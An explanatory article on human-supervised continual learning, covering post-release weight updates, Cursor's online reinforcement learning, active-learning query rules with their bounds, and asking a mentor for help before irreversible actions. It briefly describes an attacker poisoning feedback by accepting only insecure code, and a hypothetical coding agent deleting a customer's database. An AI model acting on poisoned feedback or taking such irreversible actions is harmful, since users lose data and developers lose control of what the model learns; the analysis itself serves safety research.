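# Human-supervised continual learning: AI systems that keep updating after release

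## How a released AI system keeps learning, and who supervises it

Continual learning is the practice of repeatedly updating a machine-learning model's weights as new data arrive, without retraining the model from scratch. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, and each one sets how strongly one unit of a neural network influences another. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs are useful. For most AI products, training stops before release. In human-supervised continual learning, it continues after release, and people guide it. Some supervisors label examples or correct the model's outputs, and others approve new versions. Many people supervise the model just by using the product while its developer records how they react, some of them without knowing it.

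Updating a model's weights after release could keep its knowledge current and help it stop repeating mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant, trained in January, that knows nothing of a programming library released in March and repeats a mistake its user has corrected a hundred times. But Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argued in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust a model because they expect what worked yesterday to work today, and that a model that keeps learning might behave differently from one user to the next.

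### Weights and memory

Many assistants already seem to learn from their users, for example by greeting a returning customer by name or resuming last week's project. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database, which it can consult like an attached file. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model, works on the same principle. Both methods change what the model reads but leave the weights that process the text unchanged.

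Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) uses symbols to distinguish learning in the weights from learning in context. An agent is a pair (θ, C), where θ stands for the weights and C for the context (instructions, retrieved documents and conversation history). The agent meets tasks T₁ to T_N in turn, and ℓ measures how badly it does on each. Learning in the weights means choosing θ₁ to θ_N to keep the sum of ℓ((C, θᵢ), Tᵢ) small. Learning in context means taking the weights as given and choosing C₁ to C_N to keep the sum of ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ) small.

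Letta, which develops agents with long-term memory and so has an interest in the answer, prefers storing what a system learns as text rather than in the model's weights, because people can read the text, compare versions and delete a bad entry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues on safety grounds that an operator can remove a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from trained weights. A developer can restore an older copy of the whole model, but this also removes everything useful the model has learned since that copy was made.

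Stored text also has limits, because a context window holds only so much and the model must reprocess the same notes each time. Some researchers therefore combine stored text with weight updates. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats the context as a fast-changing store for task-specific lessons and the weights as a slow-changing one. On reasoning tasks, the combination needed as little as a third of the training samples that reinforcement learning on the weights alone required. It also kept the model closer to its original version, with up to 70% less KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ.

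### One coding assistant under three regimes

One example is an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Under the first regime, its developer trains it, fixes the weights, tests the result and releases it. If a programmer rejects a suggestion that calls an obsolete function, the assistant still suggests the same function the next morning. The developer may record the rejection and use it to train version two months later, but until that version is released, every user has the same model that the testers had.

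Under the second regime, the developer gathers reactions for a few hours, computes one update from all of them, tests the new weights and releases them. One rejection among millions has almost no effect, but if thousands of programmers reject the obsolete function, the assistant may suggest it less often by the evening. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its suggestion model Tab in roughly this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect data for the next step.

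Cursor has a mathematical reason to hurry. It uses a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates, from a sample of the model's own actions, which small change in the weights would raise its average reward. The estimate is sound only if the sample came from the weights being adjusted. Once the developer updates the weights, the earlier suggestions are those of a different model, and the developer can get new ones only by putting the updated model in front of users.

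Under the third regime, rejecting a suggestion changes the weights at once, before the next suggestion appears. A single rejection can then be enough to change the model's behavior, as the exasperated programmer wants, but it may have been a careless click, and there is no time to test the update before it is used. The model in service soon differs from the one that evaluators examined, which is why the Oxford group argues that safety evaluations expire. If all users share one model, one person's correction changes the assistant for everyone. If each user has a separate copy, the developer must store, update and serve them all. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) lists this expense among the practical obstacles.

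### The update loop

The full cycle is clearest in the second regime. The cycle begins with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights that the developer can test, release or restore. Users interact with the checkpoint through a product, which logs what they do.

Next, the developer turns those logs into a training signal. People give explicit feedback on purpose, through a rating or a written correction, for example. The developer infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as whether the programmer kept or undid the edit. Datawizz (2026), which sells tools for this kind of training, describes training a customer-support model by treating a human agent's edits to a draft reply as preferences and a reopened ticket as a failure.

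Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of theirs: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Users determine p by what they accept, but even when a system learns entirely from their reactions, the developer sets that threshold by deciding how much each reaction counts.

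Not every interaction is worth training on. The developer can select examples from the log. Datawizz, for instance, picks out repeated failures and cases where users overrode the model. Alternatively, the system can query a person by asking for a label, a choice or a demonstration on a particular case. For example, an assistant might show two versions of a function and ask which is right. The procedure that decides when to ask is called the query rule.

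The developer can then update the model by adjusting all its weights or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The new checkpoint must pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before it reaches users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that includes such tests for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. A cautious developer first releases the checkpoint to a fraction of users and monitors the results. If something goes wrong, the developer rolls back to the previous checkpoint and restarts the cycle from there.

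Rolling back to an earlier version handles sudden failures better than slow ones. Each update can pass every check and still change the model slightly, and after fifty updates the model may differ a lot from the last version that was fully evaluated. This accumulated change is called drift.

### The people in the loop

A labeller, usually paid, answers prepared questions, such as whether a piece of code is correct or which of two replies is better. A mentor, perhaps a senior engineer, shows the action they would take. If the assistant asks how to repair a failing test, the mentor writes the repair. Ordinary users supervise mostly through implicit feedback while they try to get something else done. The person who approves releases decides whether a checkpoint goes out, based on test results instead of individual cases. In a small team, one engineer may do all four jobs.

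Labels are scarce because people are slow. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. If a paid labeller spent ten seconds on each, a single day's traffic would fill about 139,000 eight-hour shifts. Any such system therefore works within a label budget, the number of human answers it may use, or relies on implicit feedback, which is almost free to collect but less informative. It also has a compute budget, the amount of training computation allowed for each new piece of data. Jackson and colleagues report that their signal is so noisy that training shows no progress without large batches, so implicit feedback can require a lot of computation.

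People's attention is limited, and this limit is separate from the supply of labels. A programmer who would willingly answer one question an hour may answer the twentieth in a row without much thought. The approver has the same problem, because a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours produces 12 to 16 checkpoints a day, and somebody has to decide how closely to look at each.

Supervisors fall short in four ways that call for different defences:

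- A mistaken supervisor gives a sincere but wrong answer: a programmer marks a necessary security check as a bug.
- A silent supervisor gives none: a reviewer declines the assistant's question (an abstention), or never opens it.
- An inattentive supervisor answers without looking: a tired user accepts every suggestion to make it go away.
- An adversarial supervisor wants the model to get worse: an attacker opens many accounts and accepts only insecure code.

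Except for silence, these cases can look identical in the data. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 whether the programmer read it carefully, misunderstood it, ignored it or hoped it would do damage. To tell them apart, the developer needs information beyond the reaction itself.

### Forgetting and replay

Naive training can ruin a model even when the supervision is good. In catastrophic forgetting, training a network on new data degrades its performance on older tasks (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026, *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*). This happens because the network's abilities share the same weights, and each update changes those weights to reduce error on the new examples without accounting for the effect on other abilities. A coding assistant that trains for a week on feedback about Python may get worse at Rust. It may also get worse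 at refusing to write malware because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, no barrier separates the weights behind safe behaviour from the rest.

Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting. The developer stores old examples and mixes some into each new batch, so that training also penalizes errors on old material. This requires extra storage and computation. If half of every batch is old, half of the training effort goes to retaining what the system already knows. IBM describes two alternatives. One limits how far training can move the weights that are important to earlier tasks, as in elastic weight consolidation, a method that the AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2017. The other adds capacity for new skills.

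Sources disagree about how badly large models still forget. Transformer reports that forgetting is no less inevitable in modern language models and that some evidence suggests larger ones forget more. Lampinen argues that wider networks and pretrained ones forget less. He adds that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. That is a good argument about training that a developer plans and curates, but it applies less well to a live product that learns from whatever its users happen to do. Lampinen also cites studies in which much of the "forgotten" knowledge survived inside the network and came back once researchers retrained its output layers. Even so, a customer's assistant could stop working until it was retrained.

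### The position in late 2026

Some systems learn from use after release. Transformer cites the algorithms that choose posts on social media, which adapt to users' interests in real time. Among language models, the clearest examples are Cursor's two models, which are updated every few hours. Products that revise their notes or instructions without changing the model's weights are much more common. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning from use. It finds that the form already arriving changes memories and instructions, with a person approving the changes.

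As of early December 2026, no frontier chat model is publicly known to update its weights from individual conversations, even when a user tells it that it did a good job. According to an October 2026 column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, developers still freeze the weights before release, and nothing a model encounters afterwards changes them. The newest models were still released as numbered versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter covered the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in *AI #194* in November and called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197* in early December. Version numbers alone are weak evidence, since a company could change a model between versions without announcing it, and the Oxford group complains that developers disclose little about how often they do this. Companies may also train a later version on feedback from current chats, but that belongs to the first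 regime, with a long delay between the feedback and the update.

Some people at the leading laboratories had expected more progress on continual learning. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would outlast the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* Patel added that the effort laboratories put into designing training tasks suggested that their models still lacked the core of learning.

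Much of the excitement at the turn of the year was about Nested Learning, a Google design in which some layers change quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't have to overwrite old information. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The demonstration model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and Nested Learning's lead author doubted the method would be enough.

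With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true for chat models if continual learning means that a model keeps changing its weights while in use. His wording also allows a broader reading. Gradient Flow's definition includes memory and revised instructions, and by that standard 2026 brought a good deal of continual learning. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still maintains that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he has not yet demonstrated a cure in a commercial chatbot.

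Opinions differ on what is holding the large developers back. The Mint columnist guesses that it is safety concerns, while Lampinen stresses cost and technical difficulty. Gradient Flow considers trust as much of an obstacle as tooling, because a business would want firm answers on privacy, poisoned data, forgetting and rollback before letting a model routinely change itself. It expects weight updates to be adopted first for high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that fits suggesting code to programmers.

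## Theory: which cases to ask a human about

A query rule determines, case by case, whether one more human answer is worth requesting. Theorists study this mostly as selective sampling, the form of active learning in which cases arrive in a stream and the system must query each one on arrival or let it go. In each round, a case arrives, such as a code change that the assistant must mark as safe or unsafe. The learner predicts a label, then decides whether to ask a person for the true one. If it asks, it may adjust its weights after seeing the answer. Otherwise the weights stay the same. *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006) counts every wrong prediction as a mistake, even when the learner never sees the label. This suits a released product, because a bad suggestion harms users whether or not anybody reports it.

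A learner that chooses which cases to ask a human about can need far fewer labels. Suppose a change is unsafe exactly when its risk score, between 0 and 1, exceeds some unknown threshold. A learner that receives labels for random cases needs on the order of 1/ε of them to bring its error rate down to ε. A learner that chooses can ask about a score of 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, halving the remaining interval each time, so it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, calls this an exponential speedup. For an error rate of 0.1%, that means roughly 10 labels instead of 1,000. On a stream, the learner cannot request a case with a score of exactly 0.75, but it can wait for cases that fall where the threshold might still lie and ask only about those.

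### The main query rules

Uncertainty sampling sends a human the cases the model is least certain about, for instance those it rates between 40% and 60% likely to be unsafe. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes that score anyway. The method relies on the model being more confident when it is more likely to be right.

Query by committee replaces the single score with a vote. The developer trains several models that all fit the labels collected so far, and the system sends a case to a human when the models disagree on it. The committee has to be diverse, because models that all learned from the same narrow data may give the same wrong answer.

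Disagreement-based sampling expands the committee to include every classifier, within some chosen class, that fits all the labels so far. The CAL algorithm, which Cohn and colleagues published in 1994, asks a human for a label whenever any two of these classifiers disagree. If they all agree, the learner can infer the label without asking, provided that the class contains a perfect classifier and no earlier answer was wrong. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, note that under those conditions no other method that avoids errors altogether makes fewer requests. They add that CAL generally requires too much computation to be practical, because the set of remaining classifiers is usually enormous.

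Random querying with importance weights assumes much less about the model. For each case, the system asks a human for the label with a known probability q, and it counts each label it receives 1/q times in training. A case queried with probability one in ten therefore stands in for ten similar cases. Averaged over the random choices, each case has the same influence as if the learner had seen every label, as long as q is never zero. However, the weighting makes training noisier. When q is 1%, one answer counts as a hundred, so an unrepresentative answer can change the model a lot.

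### The margin rule

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues combine uncertainty with a coin toss. Their learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies a case's features x by the weights w and adds up the results to get the margin m. The sign of m gives the prediction, and its size shows how far the case lies from the boundary between the two labels. The learner queries with probability

b/(b + |m|),

where b is a positive number that the designer picks. With b = 1, a case with margin 0.1 triggers a query with probability 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At margin 1 the probability is 0.5, and at margin 9 it is 0.1. If the answer exposes a mistake, the learner makes the update of the Perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s: it adds the features to the weights, or subtracts them, according to the correct label.

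Their theorem holds for any sequence of cases, provided nobody chooses a case after seeing that round's coin toss. Write X for the length of the longest feature vector, and suppose that some weight vector u classifies every case correctly with a margin of at least γ. Then the expected number of mistakes, over a stream of any length, is at most

‖u‖²(2b + X²)²/(8bγ²).

With ‖u‖ = X = 1, γ = 0.1 and b = 1, the bound is 112.5 mistakes. The best choice, b = X²/2, lowers it to 100, the same as the classical guarantee for a Perceptron that sees every label. If no weight vector fits the whole stream, the bound gains a term that grows with how badly the best one fits.

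The proof explains why the learner can skip labels without weakening the bound on its mistakes. It assigns a value of b + |m| to each mistake of margin m that the learner catches, and shows that these values sum to at most a fixed total, which is 112.5 in the example with b = 1. The learner catches such a mistake with probability b/(b + |m|), so each mistake adds b to the expected sum, whatever its margin. Dividing the fixed total by b therefore bounds the expected number of mistakes, caught and uncaught. A confident mistake is less likely to be caught, but catching it does more to correct the weights.

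The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will ask few questions. If most margins stay small, it asks nearly every time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues raise this concern and respond with experiments on text, in which their learners left many labels unseen without a significant loss of accuracy. The best b also depends on the stream, which the designer has not seen yet. An adaptive version makes b grow with the square root of the number of caught mistakes, so a learner that keeps being wrong asks more often at the same margin. If b starts at 1, it reaches 10 after 99 caught mistakes (with feature vectors of length 1), and the probability of a query at margin 9 rises from 10% to about 53%. These results apply to linear classifiers, including those that work on features derived from the raw input. A developer can apply the same formula to the output of a deep network whose layers all change,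 but the proof does not cover that case.

### A million cases and ten thousand labels

A developer often sets the label budget first. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a learner that must follow one of N "experts" in each of n rounds and may see at most m labels. An expert is any source of predictions, such as one of two candidate versions of the coding assistant. The learner's regret is the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best single expert in hindsight. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds on this regret, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives a version with explicit constants.

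The learner starts with a weight of 1 for each expert and follows each with probability proportional to its weight. In every round it tosses a coin that comes up "ask" with probability q. When a label arrives, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η/q), where η is a small learning rate. Dividing by q is importance weighting again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays within its budget and its regret is at most

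2n√(ln N/m) + 6n√(ln(4N/δ)/m).

With a million rounds, 10,000 labels, two experts and δ = 0.05, the textbook's formula sets q at about 0.0097, just under 1%, so that the coin tosses seldom call for more than 10,000 labels. Each observed mistake then lowers an expert's weight by about 1.2%. The bound comes to roughly 16,700 + 135,200, or about 152,000 extra mistakes, most of which allow for bad luck in the coin tosses. That is about 15 extra mistakes per hundred cases, which would do little to reassure a developer who needed a firm guarantee.

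The textbook also shows that for every learner that asks for at most m labels, some stream forces an expected regret of at least 0.14n/√m, which is 1,400 extra mistakes here. This lower bound is about a hundred times below the upper bound because the constants in the proofs are loose, but in both bounds the regret per case shrinks in proportion to 1/√m and does not depend on the length of the stream. Halving the regret per case therefore takes four times as many labels, but a billion cases need no more labels than a million for the same rate of extra error. With every label visible, the regret per case would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting the labels a hundredfold, from a million to 10,000, makes the guaranteed rate of extra error about ten times higher.

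The learner in this theorem chooses at random when to ask. Since it already achieves the best possible rate, a cleverer query rule can improve only the constants on the worst streams. Larger gains are possible only on easier streams. Castro, Hellström and van Erven, in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, designed a learner that asks often enough to keep the optimal regret on hard streams and asks less often on easy ones. When one expert's error rate is lower than all the others' by a gap of Δ, this learner needs on the order of √n/Δ² labels over n rounds. For a million rounds and a gap of ten percentage points, that is about 100,000 labels, ignoring constants. In a simulation of 50,000 rounds, its regret was slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every label.

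*Prediction Learning and Games* also describes a "lazy" learner that keeps following the same expert until a new label arrives, so it switches at most as often as it asks for a label. This is useful when each switch means releasing a different model. The same kind of bound holds, but only if the learner's choices do not affect the stream, and users react to what an assistant suggests.

The timing of the answer matters too. In the work above, the learner acts first and then finds out whether it was right. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can ask which action is best before it acts, in k of T rounds. It proves that if these answers are the only feedback, the best achievable regret is of the order of the smaller of T/√k and T²/k². For a million rounds, both expressions equal 10,000 at k = 10,000. At k = 100,000, T/√k is still about 3,160, while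 T²/k² has fallen to 100. Advance answers therefore reduce regret below the order of T/√k only when the learner gets many of them, in this example more than about 10,000.

### How a learner stays confidently wrong

Uncertainty sampling can miss confident mistakes, however many labels it collects. Suppose 2% of the code changes call an unfamiliar encryption library, and the assistant marks all of them safe with margin 9, although all are unsafe. If it asks a human only when the margin is below 1, it never asks about these changes. The labels it receives all concern other code, so they may improve its accuracy there but can't correct its mistakes about the library. In a million cases, it makes 20,000 of these mistakes and detects none. Its statistics would still look reassuring, because the labelled cases are the ones it found difficult and its accuracy on those is rising.

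A small rate of random queries fixes this. If the system also asks about 1% of all cases, whatever the margin, it gets its first label from the encryption group after 5,000 cases on average, and about 200 such labels over the full million. Importance weights matter as much as the queries, because hundreds of labels from near the boundary could otherwise outweigh a handful from the encryption group. Each label requested at a rate of 1% counts as a hundred, which restores the group to its true share of the stream. The margin rule already includes this fix, because its query probability never reaches zero. With b = 1, it would ask about one in ten of these cases and would probably find the problem within the first thousand or so changes.

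Querying a random 1% of a million cases takes 10,000 labels, the whole budget of the earlier example, and can still miss rare errors. If the misjudged group makes up one case in 10,000, a million cases contain about 100 of them, and there is about a 37% chance that the sample includes none. For rare and serious errors, the developer needs another way to choose cases, such as a list of dangerous functions that always trigger a query.

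### When choosing saves almost nothing

As the encryption example suggests, some problems have no question whose answer eliminates half of the remaining possibilities. Active learning finds a threshold with exponentially fewer labels because it can ask such questions. But suppose that all code is safe except for one unknown pattern, which could be any of 1,000 equally common ones. Each answer of "safe" rules out only one pattern, so even a systematic search takes about 500 questions on average.

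Noise in reviewers' answers has a similar effect. If competent reviewers would call a change unsafe 51% of the time, telling that apart from 49% takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, answers. Zhu credits Kääriäinen (2006) with using this to show that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε² labels to come within ε of the best possible error rate. Choosing which cases to ask about does not help, because even a single case on which reviewers are almost evenly split can require this many answers.

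Active learning again saves labels if evenly split cases are rare. Under Massart noise, the chance of the more common answer always exceeds 50% by at least a fixed amount, so the learner can repeat each question a fixed number of times, take the majority and carry on bisecting. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, model intermediate conditions with an exponent α that grows as cases near the boundary become scarcer. Once α exceeds about 0.73, their selective learner improves faster per label than one that queries everything. As α grows without limit, so that no cases lie near the boundary, the gap becomes exponential. Whether active learning saves labels therefore depends on how many cases in the stream lie near the boundary, which the developer usually doesn't know in advance.

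### Letting the learner decline

The learner can also get around the noise bound by handing hard cases to someone else. This kind of abstention is different from a supervisor's refusal to answer. Zhu uses a scoring rule from Chow (1970) in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 1/2 − γ for an abstention, slightly less than the expected penalty for a coin toss. With γ = 0.01, the penalty for abstaining is 0.49.

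This makes learning much easier. For each kind of case, the learner estimates the probability of "unsafe" and keeps a range of plausible values around the estimate. It predicts "unsafe" if the whole range lies above one half and "safe" if the whole range lies below. If the range is no wider than γ/2 and still includes one half, the case is close enough to a coin toss that abstaining is acceptable. Getting the range that narrow takes on the order of 1/γ² labels, no matter how small ε is. For γ = 0.01 and a target of ε = 0.0001, that is 10,000 labels instead of 100 million, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class.

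Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed in 2021 that abstention can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed under any noise, but nobody knew how to run their method efficiently in general. Zhu replaces its computationally demanding steps with repeated weighted regressions, which standard software can do. He assumes the model class contains the true probabilities, but also gives an extension for classes that do not.

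Zhu's result depends on comparing the learner with the best classifier that must always predict. If the learner is instead compared with the best classifier that may abstain, the savings in labels vanish, because the learner has to find exactly where abstaining becomes better than predicting, which again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. Zhu calls this stricter comparison unreasonable, since a learner that has already determined that "unsafe" is the likelier label can just predict it. That is fair as far as accuracy goes, but in a product each abstention may go to a human reviewer and use up the attention that the query rule was supposed to save. Zhu's algorithm limits this by abstaining only on cases where the two labels really are almost equally likely.

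The same algorithm avoids another failing of uncertainty sampling. Besides missing errors that any reviewer would spot, a learner that asks whenever it is unsure can use up its budget on questions with no settled answer, such as which of two equivalent coding styles a user will prefer. Neither answer would make it much more accurate. Zhu constructs problems in which every learner of this kind has an excess error of at least order 1/B when given a sufficiently large budget of B labels, while the excess error of his own algorithm can be made as small as the designer wishes.

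### Trading errors against questions

In practice a developer cares about mistakes and requests for help together. Réveillard and colleagues score both on one scale for systems that answer customers' questions or pass them to a human expert. In their experiments a correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −10 and a call to the expert scores −1. A guess that is wrong with probability p scores 1 − 11p on average, so guessing beats asking when p is below 2/11, or about 18%. The learner sees the right answer only when it asks. Its regret is how far its score falls below that of an oracle that always knows the answer without asking.

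Their Conservative Hull-based Classifier never mislabels a case. Suppose each case is a single number and each label covers one unbroken interval. If the expert has labelled 0.2 and 0.4 "safe", everything between them must also be safe, so the learner labels those cases without asking. It asks about anything outside the confirmed ranges. With N labels and T cases drawn independently from a fixed distribution, it makes at most 2N ln(T + 1) calls to the expert on average, or about 55 for two labels and a million cases. A matching lower bound shows that the regret of any method must grow at least in proportion to log T for some arrangement of the labels.

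With more features, the intervals become convex hulls, the smallest convex shapes that contain the confirmed cases. With d features, the bound is of order (log T)^d, which still grows slowly with T but is useful only when d is small. The hulls cover little of the space until the number of labelled cases is exponential in d. The text models in the experiments represent each question with between 784 and 4,096 numbers, and with that many features the cautious learner would ask about almost every case.

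Réveillard and colleagues therefore add a threshold τ between 0 and 1. The learner guesses a label if the case is at most τ times as far from that label's hull as from any other hull. At τ = 0 it is the cautious learner again, and at τ = 1 it almost never asks once it has seen every label. On questions from the website Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups, this version had the lowest regret of the four methods compared, and it did best with high thresholds, which make it guess more often. But the evidence for this version is experimental, and nobody has proved a regret bound for it. The existing guarantee covers the cautious version, which is impractical for language data.

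The assumption of a fixed distribution is essential here, because every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to T if an adversary picks the cases. The adversary can place each case where the boundary between two labels might still lie, so the learner either pays for the expert nearly every time or keeps risking an error. The margin rule's guarantee for arbitrary sequences does not contradict this, because it is strong only when some classifier separates the cases by a clear margin, which prevents the adversary from placing cases close to the boundary. Both approaches also measure errors on a common scale and so treat them as tolerable, whereas a learner facing irreversible errors has to consult a mentor before it acts.

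### When feedback comes only after a failure

In many products, the system does not choose its questions. A developer releases a model, users tolerate it until it does something wrong, and their complaints prompt a revision. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) models this cycle with a framework Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. In each round the learner proposes a complete hypothesis, which represents deploying a version of the model. The environment either accepts it, which ends learning, or returns a counterexample, a case this version gets wrong, with its correct label. The learner does better the fewer versions it has to deploy.

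In the worst case this number is very large. Suppose exactly one of n functions in a codebase is unsafe, and each version of the assistant must flag exactly one function. If the feedback only ever reveals that the flagged function is safe, each attempt rules out one function, and the learner may need n − 1 attempts. But a version that flags the wrong function makes two errors, because it also misses the unsafe one. If users report one of the two errors at random, each complaint has a one-in-two chance of identifying the unsafe function, so the learner needs about two complaints on average, however large n is.

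Braverman and colleagues generalise this with symmetric counterexamples. The rule that selects the complaint may depend on where the deployed version and the correct one differ, but not on which of them is deployed. Random complaints qualify, and so does a rule that always reports the simplest failure. Then the smallest achievable number of deployments is proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the model class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path of answers fits some model in the class. The class with one unsafe function has dimension 1.

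They also compare corrections with complaints that don't give the right output. If users report only that an output was wrong, learning a class with Littlestone dimension d and k possible labels takes at most on the order of d·k·log k deployments, and for some classes no learner can do better. With two labels the difference disappears, because "not safe" means "unsafe". With 100 possible labels, k·log k is about 460, so a learner can need a few hundred times as many deployments when users only reject suggestions as when they correct them. This is a worst-case ratio and it ignores constants, but it explains why a developer might try to get written corrections from users who would rather press undo.

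The model also makes the optimistic assumptions that the class is finite and contains a fully correct version, and that counterexamples are truthful. Most importantly, the environment accepts a version as soon as users find it good enough, even if it still makes errors that nobody notices. In the encryption example, a programmer who cannot tell that the code is unsafe will not complain, so the faulty version stays in use.

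## Theory: asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

The learners described so far could recover from their mistakes, but a coding assistant that can run commands may delete a customer's only copy of a database, and later good work cannot restore the data. To avoid such errors, the learner has to recognise before it acts that it needs help.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms with proven regret bounds learn by trying everything. Many take a random action on a small share of steps, so they eventually learn what each action does. If one of 100 possible commands is fatal and the learner chooses at random on 1% of steps, it runs the fatal command after 10,000 steps on average. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state that permanently destroys value a "trap" and points out that algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

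Theorists usually get their guarantees by excluding irreversible damage from the problem or from their measure of regret. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others reset the learner to its starting state at regular intervals, which works for a video game but not for a customer's deleted database. A third method compares the learner with the best policy only in the states the learner has reached. Once the learner has deleted the database, every action is equally useless, so the learner matches the best policy from then on and its measured regret stops growing.

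### "Heaven or Hell"

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The learner has no way to tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, a learner that guesses has an expected regret of about 500,000 over a million steps. No algorithm can do better both when the first action leads to Heaven and when the second does. Avoiding untested actions doesn't help, because the learner has to take one of them to reach Heaven. If the learner can ask someone who knows which action is right, one answer is enough to solve the problem.

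In this model, the agent observes the current state at each step and decides whether to ask a mentor for help. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action before choosing its own. It gets no other feedback, not even its own rewards. The next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, some states cannot be reached from others, and nobody resets the agent. The model allows infinitely many states because a real system rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

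Regret here is the total reward the mentor would be expected to collect from the same starting point, minus what the agent collects. The mentor's reward is counted along the mentor's own path, so regret grows with every step the agent spends in Hell when the mentor would have been in Heaven. As the number of steps T grows, both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help have to approach zero. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since the agent can avoid regret by always asking or meet the limit on asking by never doing so.

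### Survival as a product

Averaging performance over steps hides permanent damage. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore defines the payoff μ(s, a) as the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and this total regret has to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

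The agent can't ask about everything, so it has to carry over what it learned in one state to others like it. The assumption that allows this is called local generalization:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the numerical descriptions of two states, and L is a constant. The left side is the change in the survival chance if the agent, in state s, copies what the mentor did in s′. With L = 1 and two states 0.001 apart, copying lowers the survival chance by at most 0.001. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, good numerical descriptions would place the two spots far apart.

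Local generalization alone is not enough, because small errors add up. Suppose the states from 0 to 1 are divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. In the 2024 paper's construction with L = 1, a wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that step by at most 0.00005, and by 0.000025 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. Over a million steps it guesses wrong at least about 450,000 times, so its chance of survival is at most about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the right action in every section is certain to survive. The paper proves more generally that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, some problem makes catastrophe almost certain.

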